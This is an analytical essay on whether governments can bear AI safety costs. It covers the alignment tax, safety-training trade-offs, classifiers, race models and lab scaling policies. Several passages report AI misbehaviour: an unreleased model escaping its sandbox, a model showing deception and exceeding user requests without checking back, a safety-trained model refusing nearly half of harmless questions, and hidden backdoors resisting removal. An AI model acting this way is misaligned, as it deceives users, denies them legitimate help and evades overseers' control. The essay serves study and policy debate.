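# Can states bear the cost of AI safety measures that private developers cannot?

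## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States. They fund this work with money from customers and investors, and they largely decide for themselves how much to test a system before releasing it. As the systems have grown more powerful, politicians, researchers and some company executives have asked whether the state, meaning a national government, should take over some or all of the work. One reason they give is that safety takes time and money, which competing companies can spare little of, while a government has more money and doesn't need to make a profit.

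A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, limits the term to models that took more computing power to train than any before them and that may threaten national security. The safety cost is whatever speed, capability or money a developer gives up to make such a model safer. Researchers call much of this cost the "alignment tax", where alignment means the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the tax as a burden of computation and time that slows development. If a company holds back a finished model for two months of testing, the safety cost includes those two months and the computing power used in the tests.

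A lead is how far a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, in time or in capability. The larger the lead, the longer a developer or country can delay for safety work without falling behind. A developer six months ahead can spend two months on testing and still come first, but one that is only a month ahead would lose its lead.

### Four premises

The simplest case for state control assumes that the first developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at every intellectual task, wins everything. Each company then has reason to put capability ahead of safety, since caution may only let a less careful developer win. On this argument, the government should therefore ban private work on the largest models and hire the researchers who lose their jobs into a single agency. Without domestic rivals, the agency would have less reason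 to fear coming second and could put more effort into alignment. Its system would probably also serve the public better than a privately owned one.

Put as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Safety measures have a cost.
2. Competition stops private developers from paying it.
3. A state has the means to pay it.
4. A state that has the means will choose to pay.

The premise about cost assumes that safety and capability draw on the same limited resources. Where a safety measure also improves the product, a company will pay for it without the state's help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts AGI with most industries, where skipping a test risks a failed product and a damaged reputation. With AGI, the tests may determine whether the result is valuable or ruinous for everyone, so calling them a "tax" is rather misleading.

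The premise about competition has a plausible mechanism. Belfield argues that market rivals, shareholders and finite cash reserves all push a company to release its systems quickly. Schneier and Sanders (2026) add some historical support in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They recall that the founders of both companies set out to be safer than the corporations they distrusted, and argue that market incentives then turned both into corporations of the same kind. But "stops" is too strong, because a private developer has borne a safety cost, at least for a while. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organizations, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The premise is more believable as a claim about how much companies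 will pay for safety, and for how long.

The state's means include money and security. Belfield estimates that a computing cluster for frontier models could eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so much that even the largest company would be betting its future on it, and that a trillion-dollar cluster would likely need a state. Citing research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) says in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

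### Having the means and choosing to pay

A government with the means to fund safety measures may not choose to. Much of the dispute over state control depends on this difference between capacity and willingness, and people on both sides confuse the two without noticing. Belfield points out that successive US governments could have borrowed trillions of dollars for the move to clean energy, but said they would not and tried to attract private investment instead. He expects Washington to treat advanced AI in much the same way.

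One good reason to expect a state to be more willing than a company to adopt safety measures is that a government answers, to some degree, for everyone in the country, so it has to deal with the harm from a large accident. A company does not bear most of the harm its product does to strangers. Belfield makes this point when he compares possible projects for building advanced AI. He ranks a national project better than a private one on safety but worse on the risks of setting off a race, violent conflict, and misuse. The rankings are his own judgments, not measurements, but they show how a project could be more careful internally while making the world around it more dangerous.

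Critics of a state takeover raised similar objections early on. Public money might simply buy faster progress. A race between nations could be more hostile than a race between companies, and could even lead to sabotage or war. Officials have had less expertise in catastrophic AI risks than the staff of the leading companies, and have seemed to care less about them. A defender can answer that the agency would hire those same staff, and that a government could present its work as a project for all humanity. But American officials have mostly talked about AI as a contest with China, which weakens the second answer.

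The best-known official proposal for a centralized project, a single government-directed effort in place of competing domestic developers, is a plan to race for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made the proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation, as MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) likewise describes the goal as being the first to achieve AGI. The Commission's next annual report still urged lawmakers to keep the country ahead of China, in quantum technology as well as AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

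So the Commission wanted the state's resources to speed up development, not to make it safer. Its recommendation is only advice, and a body whose job is to watch China will tend to see a race. Still, anyone who hopes a Manhattan Project for AI would be the cautious option has to explain why its sponsors would want caution.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is a good idea, but she lists the safeguards one would need: risk thresholds that halt development, a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse the next step, protected channels for dissenting staff, and an option to abandon the race. She warns that without enough caution, such a project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. These safeguards would be unnecessary if state control were enough to make a project willing to take safety measures.

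In mid-2026, according to The Cairo Review, the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's most capable model, because officials believed that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the restriction was unjustified. This shows that a government racing China will sometimes accept a delay, but it is weak evidence for the fourth premise because officials gave no specifics in public and Anthropic bore the cost.

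### Buyer, regulator, funder, owner

Who bears the cost depends on the role that the state takes, and ownership is only one possibility.

A state that buys AI can pay extra for a safer product or press the supplier to loosen its limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already in classified government systems, clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over two uses it refused to allow: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

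As a regulator, the state makes companies pay for safety measures, ideally all of them at once so that none falls behind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order lasted until January 2025.

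A state acting as a funder spends public money but leaves the work to private companies. Under the CHIPS Act, for example, the US government subsidizes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build factories in America. A government could attach safety conditions to such funding.

As an owner, the state holds some or all of the company. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mocks Republicans for embracing public stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists. Senior officials have also held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, as Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A small stake may do little for safety, because it brings limited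 control and the government gains when the company sells more, which gives it little reason to slow the company down.

Many observers expect the roles of state and private developer to blend through soft nationalization, in which a government gradually increases its control over AI companies without taking ownership of them. Officials might begin with reporting requirements and inspections, then demand approval for large training runs, security clearances for key researchers or a government representative on the board. These observers think a full takeover is unlikely because private investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry and some frontier labs are deeply integrated into corporations such as Google. They also think a government can get most of what it wants from a few well-chosen controls. On this model, the government's goal is national security, which will sometimes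 call for more safety and sometimes for more speed.

The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and describes it in three stages. The first is visibility, through reporting and model evaluations. The second is conditional permission, in which the government has a say over risky releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development and priority access to computing hardware. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if all of this failed or a crisis struck. Thierer instead uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, so two people arguing over the phrase may mean different things by it.

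State control in any of these forms could also lead to power concentration, in which political, military or economic control shifts to a small group. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government can monitor it and can use far more force.

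### Who wants state ownership, and who opposes it

Few supporters of public ownership make the cost argument in full. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which, on his reading, regulators would step in only when a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause a billion dollars of damage. After some readers took the column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, that the matter is "a sovereignty question", and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. His argument is about who should decide, and a public owner could still build AI just as fast.

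Schneier and Sanders come closer to the safety argument. They would turn OpenAI's and Anthropic's research into something like national laboratories and run their computing like a water or power utility. They argue that a public agency could limit training runs according to public cost and benefit, whereas companies now compete through ever larger ones. Their plan applies only if the financial markets reject the two companies.

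OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). He added that such a project did not seem very likely on the current path.

The opponents mostly question the state's capacity. Thierer sees markets as a process of discovery in which firms try out competing ideas, and argues that public ownership would instead have officials choose which companies and technical solutions to support. He expects this to reduce innovation, competition and free speech. He rejects all government ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites the failed launch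 of Healthcare.gov and the billions that the tax service needed to update its old software. He argues that a government lab would have to compete with the richest companies in history for scarce engineers and chips, while politicians fought over where to put the data centers and which newspapers the model should rely on. He thinks a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished."

That last charge describes a real problem, even for someone who wants AI development to slow down. Nighohossian is writing partly against the columnist Ezra Klein's idea of a "public option", a government model that would compete with the private ones. If that model falls behind, its caution protects nobody, because private developers keep advancing without it. If it keeps up, the companies have one more rival. Developers still compete in both cases, so the cost argument works only if the state replaces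 the private developers or binds them all. Thierer would accept a version of the second course, since he prefers broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations to public ownership. Rules of that kind can make every developer pay a safety cost without the government running any models.

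## How much speed, capability and money do safety measures cost?

A safety rule that binds every developer still burdens each of them, and it is hard to judge whether a company or a state could bear that burden without knowing roughly how large it is. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, discussed how researchers could reduce this burden, known as the alignment tax. The alternative, as EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarizes his view, is to pay the tax, for instance by getting all developers to accept it together. State control is one way to pay it, but a state would have little to pay if researchers could shrink the tax to almost nothing.

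### Costs paid once and costs paid on every query

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Leike (2022) wrote while leading safety work at OpenAI, divides the cost of alignment into three taxes. The performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment. The development tax is the researchers' time, the computing and the pay for people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. The computing that safeguards use on every query and security against theft are two further costs, which need separate treatment because they behave differently.

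Leike suggests measuring lost performance in computing. If the aligned model needs T percent more computing per query to do as well as the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. A model that must write two answers to every question and keep the better one pays 100 percent. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing, so it pays 30 percent. (Leike wrote 40 percent, and a reader of Leike's post on LessWrong corrected the sum.)

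Suppose the safety research for a new model costs $100 million. A developer that answers 100 billion queries with the model spends a tenth of a cent on each, while one that answers a billion spends ten cents. A fixed cost like this is hardest for small developers to bear, but a state or a group of companies could pay it once and share the results. A safeguard that adds 20 percent to the computing for each query raises both developers' computing bills by that proportion for as long as anyone uses the model.

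A fixed cost can also grow a lot before it matters. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment research for the next model, at 1 percent of that model's development cost. If using safer but clumsier research systems added 1,000 percent to the research cost, it would still be only 11 percent of the development cost. He notes that safety measures must not burden the next model much more than the last, or the losses will compound from one generation to the next.

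### What safety training does to capability

Early results were encouraging. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), Amanda Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that large models lost little capability when a written prompt steered their behavior. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training removed most of the loss.

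On another measure, InstructGPT's training improved the model. Leike reports that human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original hadn't been trained to help them. Canale cites another study in which feedback training made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved the test scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. Customers want alignment that makes a model more helpful, but refusing dangerous requests is harder to sell because the person who makes the request gets nothing from the refusal.

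The question came up again in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two sets of examples, DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning before the answer. They tested the model on three sets of mathematics and science problems and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

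| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

The flat refusals made the model almost harmless but roughly halved its accuracy, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. With a different reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science problems from 49.49 to 41.41 percent without reducing harmful answers.

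These losses are large, but each safety training run took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight graphics processors, and Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of how developers build such models. Their results are therefore better evidence about crude safety training than about the losses a leading company would face.

Researchers soon found ways to lose less. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the safety training adjusts the rest, as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step of training, they calculate one change to the model's parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, they remove the part of the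 safety change that would damage reasoning. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient (the lists of numbers that determine the two changes), the corrected safety gradient is

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

The product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative when the two gradients conflict. When they agree, the minimum is zero and the safety gradient does not change. The protection is only approximate because it leaves out effects that grow with step size.

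The safety measure worked well on the tests that Sun and colleagues chose. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average score for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.50 to 64.82. A model with 14 billion parameters became slightly more capable. For the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, a general knowledge score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

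Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but they define the tax as a loss of reasoning. They also tested models on harmless questions that look like harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67 percent of these. The safety-trained version refused 47.67 percent, and its safety results match those of the model with the good reasoning scores. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the figure to 22.33 percent but made the model slightly less safe. Such questions are meant to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. Still, refusing legitimate questions is a loss of capability that mathematics tests don't measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and warns against assuming that usefulness must suffer. That seems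 right, provided that the measure of usefulness counts false refusals.

### Safeguards that run on every query

Developers also put classifiers around a finished model. These smaller AI systems detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic reports that an early set increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by the company's researchers, says the overhead and the refusals limited where Anthropic could use the system.

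The system that replaced the early classifiers runs a light check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this system uses a fortieth of the computing of a baseline that examines every exchange in full, and that it refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic. The recurring cost of the classifiers had been close to a quarter of the computing bill (23.7 percent), and it fell sharply within about a year. The new figure can't be found by dividing 23.7 percent by 40, because the baseline is not the early system.

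Anthropic offers the same 2026 model with two levels of safeguards, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Mythos 5, for selected organizations, lacks some of the safeguards in Fable 5, the public version. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. *Behold Mythos!* reported that even with these limits, Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. Anthropic charges the same price for both versions, so customers don't pay separately for the classifiers.

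Safeguards affect some users much more than the average. Anthropic's technical account of the models reports that Fable 5 does about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, so security researchers lose most of the newer model's advantage. Anthropic also blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology queries at launch. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards have few drawbacks.

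### Staff and security

Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that developing InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. He thinks most of that expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, that share would shrink as models become more expensive, unless larger models bring harder problems.

In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The main loss was probably whatever those people would otherwise have built. Money alone doesn't make up for that loss when few people have the necessary skills.

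Protecting a model against theft requires spending on secure buildings and hardware, and it can slow research because fewer staff can work freely with the model's weights. Neither Leike nor Anthropic estimates the cost. As one small part of this protection, Fable 5 hands a request to the older model if a classifier flags possible distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Stopping a determined foreign state from stealing the weights would cost far more, and RAND's research suggests companies may not manage it alone.

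### What a delay costs

Leike recalls that OpenAI needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned product, and later about three months for a similar job because it could reuse data and code. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, roughly two months later. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until the biology classifier was more precise would have added "weeks or months", and it chose to let the model refuse too many requests instead. Developers can often reduce one burden of safety by increasing another, so a short delay may only mean that users get a less capable model.

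Other delays have no fixed end. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had suspended its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and had not said when it would resume. OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests.

We can express a delay as lost capability relative to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer three months behind would score about 3.5 points below the frontier (14 × 3/12).

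Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate of 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress, so in theory Anthropic could have spent three months on extra safety work and stayed ahead. But by November 17, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. A lead worth months of average progress can close in about a week because a rival may have its next model almost ready.

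The result also depends on how fast the frontier advances. Before reasoning models, it rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a five-point lead would equal ten months of progress. If it now rises by 20 points a year, the same lead equals three months, and a three-month delay would erase it. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch AI's projected trend for that week, so progress may have sped up.

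The index is also a crude measure. According to Globaia, a website that charts the data, the scale is arbitrary, and older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index as new models and tests arrive. The 90 percent range for the original Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the 3.5 points in the example. The index also doesn't measure revenue or customer loyalty, and a general score can hide a large advantage in one dangerous skill, such as hacking.

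A company that holds back a finished model for three months loses three months of sales, but its research may not fall behind at all, because it can use the model internally and keep training the next one. Suspending a training run is more likely to set the company back the full 3.5 points.

### The cost of assurance

Most measurements so far cover methods that make a model refuse harmful requests or that filter those requests out. Getting good evidence that a system is safe may cost far more once systems do work that people cannot easily check. Leike expects this difficulty to make today's alignment methods stop working at some point, and past costs would then be a poor guide to future ones.

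Canale looked for studies that directly measured how the effort of alignment grows with a model's size and found none. Canale proposes the formula B = aN^α, where B is the effort needed to reduce one risk to a fixed level, N is the size of the model, and a and α are constants to be measured. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Using public data on small classifiers, Canale found an α of 0.60 for the computing needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10 percent. At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing.

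Canale also ran experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, while the trend for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was unclear. Another test used a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior when the trigger was known, but without that knowledge, safety training failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. Repairing a known fault can take little effort, but assurance also requires finding unknown faults.

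Safety work on small models may lead developers to underestimate how much work larger models need. Suppose one risk takes 100 × N^0.5 hours to fix in a model of size N, and another takes N^1.2 hours. At N = 1, the second risk accounts for about 1 percent of the work, and a researcher could easily overlook it. At N = 10,000, it accounts for 86 percent. Canale proves this more generally for cases where the work for each risk adds up to the total, but makes no claim about which pattern holds for current frontier models. Until someone measures the pattern, neither a company nor a government can say how much money or time to set aside for assurance.

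## Can competing private developers pay that cost?

Even without a figure for the cost of assurance, we can model how much safety a company would choose when every delay helps a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, does this with a small mathematical model. In the model, the choice depends on how far ahead the leading developer is and how much its rivals mind losing.

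### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to someone else. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

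Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's system works with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e) on average. The follower can also overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its system then works with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected gain. Overtaking pays when

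s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

A leader that wants to stay in front therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e. It has no wish to go lower, because its own expected gain from winning is s. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level s is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower then expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from accepting defeat and no more than 0.2 from overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would expect 0.3 from accepting defeat and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would cut its safety. The same lead would allow complete safety if enmity were 0.2, but a safety level of only 0.2 if enmity were 1.

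Both teams would be better off if the follower let the leader take full precautions. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But once the leader had committed to full precautions, the follower could get almost 0.8 by overtaking it.

Extra teams raise the chance of disaster in this model because they narrow the capability gap between the best two teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ, so the average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). With µ at 0.4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73 percent for two teams and 87 percent for five. This is a good argument for merging domestic developers into one project, though foreign rivals would remain.

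Information about capabilities can also add to the danger. With the same numbers and two teams, the chance of disaster is 60 percent if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 73 percent if both teams know both capabilities. AI companies publish test scores and sell their models to one another's staff, so they are probably closer to the second case, at least for released models.

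### What the race model leaves out

Anthropic and OpenAI can't use the formula to work out how many weeks they could spend on testing and still stay ahead. The lead Δ is in the same units as safety, and nobody knows how to convert months or benchmark points into those units. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows development, but some safety training makes a product better, as it did for InstructGPT.

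The race model also leaves out customers, courts, regulators and employees who might quit, all of which could push the safety level above Δ/e. For example, a bank might pay more for a system that doesn't leak its records, so a company that sells such a system can increase its safety and its revenue together.

Another simplification in the race model may overstate how careful companies are. The model treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, so the follower considers all of the harm before cutting safety. A real company would bear only part of that harm, as Belfield noted when comparing private projects with national ones.

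Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, examined these outside incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They observe that drug companies also want to be first to market, yet don't usually keep cutting safety to get there. They explain that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made failures expensive in established industries. The same forces act on AI companies but appear to be weaker.

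Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't be confident that paying more gets them a safer one. The developer may not know how safe it is either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't pay damages beyond what it and its insurers own. Its shareholders therefore lose no more from a disaster that costs ten times the company's value than from one that just bankrupts it.

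Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always worth much. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and AI development may be a continuous contest with no end. If a first place lasts only about a week, as Fable 5.2's did in November, losing it shouldn't be a catastrophe for the company, so a delay hurts it less than it would in a race with one prize. But an AI able to speed up AI research might turn a small lead into a large one.

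### When one company can trust another

Askell and colleagues describe safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them were careful but each expects to gain by being less careful. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and defects if it doesn't. If p is its estimate of the chance that a rival will cooperate, it should cooperate when

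p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *a* is the value to a company when both companies are careful, *b* when only it is careful, *c* when it cuts safety while its rival is careful, and *d* when both cut safety.

A small penalty for cutting safety can make a company's trust in its rival matter when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a company's payoff is 8 if both companies are careful (a), 0 if only it is careful (b), 9 if only its rival is careful (c) and 3 if neither is (d). The company then does better by cutting safety however much it trusts its rival, because its payoff is higher whatever the rival does. Now suppose that lost customers, lawsuits or fines take 2 away from any company that cuts safety. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, the company does better by being careful when 8p > 7p + (1 − p), that is, when p is above 50 percent.

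Askell and colleagues argue that close competition makes cooperation harder because each company gains more by exploiting the other's caution. They think repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since companies can build trust and retaliate against a cheat. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. In the race model, that is a promise to have almost no enmity. Eight years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level and still competing.

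### Safety policies with an eye on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally matched each level of capability with the safeguards it required. It also committed to pausing development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what other developers did.

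In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives a fuller version of the argument. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up its promise because of a competitive problem it only expected.

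Anthropic now makes some of its commitments depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
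| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment closely resembles the result of the race model, in which the leader gives up some of its lead for safety and stops when the lead is gone. None of the commitments requires a delay in a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the most dangerous kind of race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but the company would make that decision when the case arose.

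These clauses may already matter. "Highly capable" refers to models that could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, so Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence that no competitor was close.

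OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition limits how far OpenAI can relax its requirements, but it requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

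Clauses of this kind aren't always excuses. A company that stops while a careless rival continues may achieve nothing, and a promise nobody believes has little value. But the revision also damaged trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and that some now put no weight on any lab's promises, so p in the cooperation game has fallen.

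### What the companies gave up in 2026

The claim that private developers cannot bear these costs fits their conduct in the second half of 2026 much less well. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

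On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Beaumont (2026) adds in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had become more persistent at completing tasks.

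This case is useful because the fault was closely related to a quality customers want in an agent, that it keeps working until the job is done. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior. It gave up a finished product that many customers would probably have liked, in a market where its main rival was at least as strong.

The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks for a replacement. The company was also short of computing power. In September it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription to save capacity for existing customers, as Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by holding back a new product. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due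 to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over the misuse of its models. OpenAI's safety concern may still have been sincere, but the company might have decided differently under less pressure.

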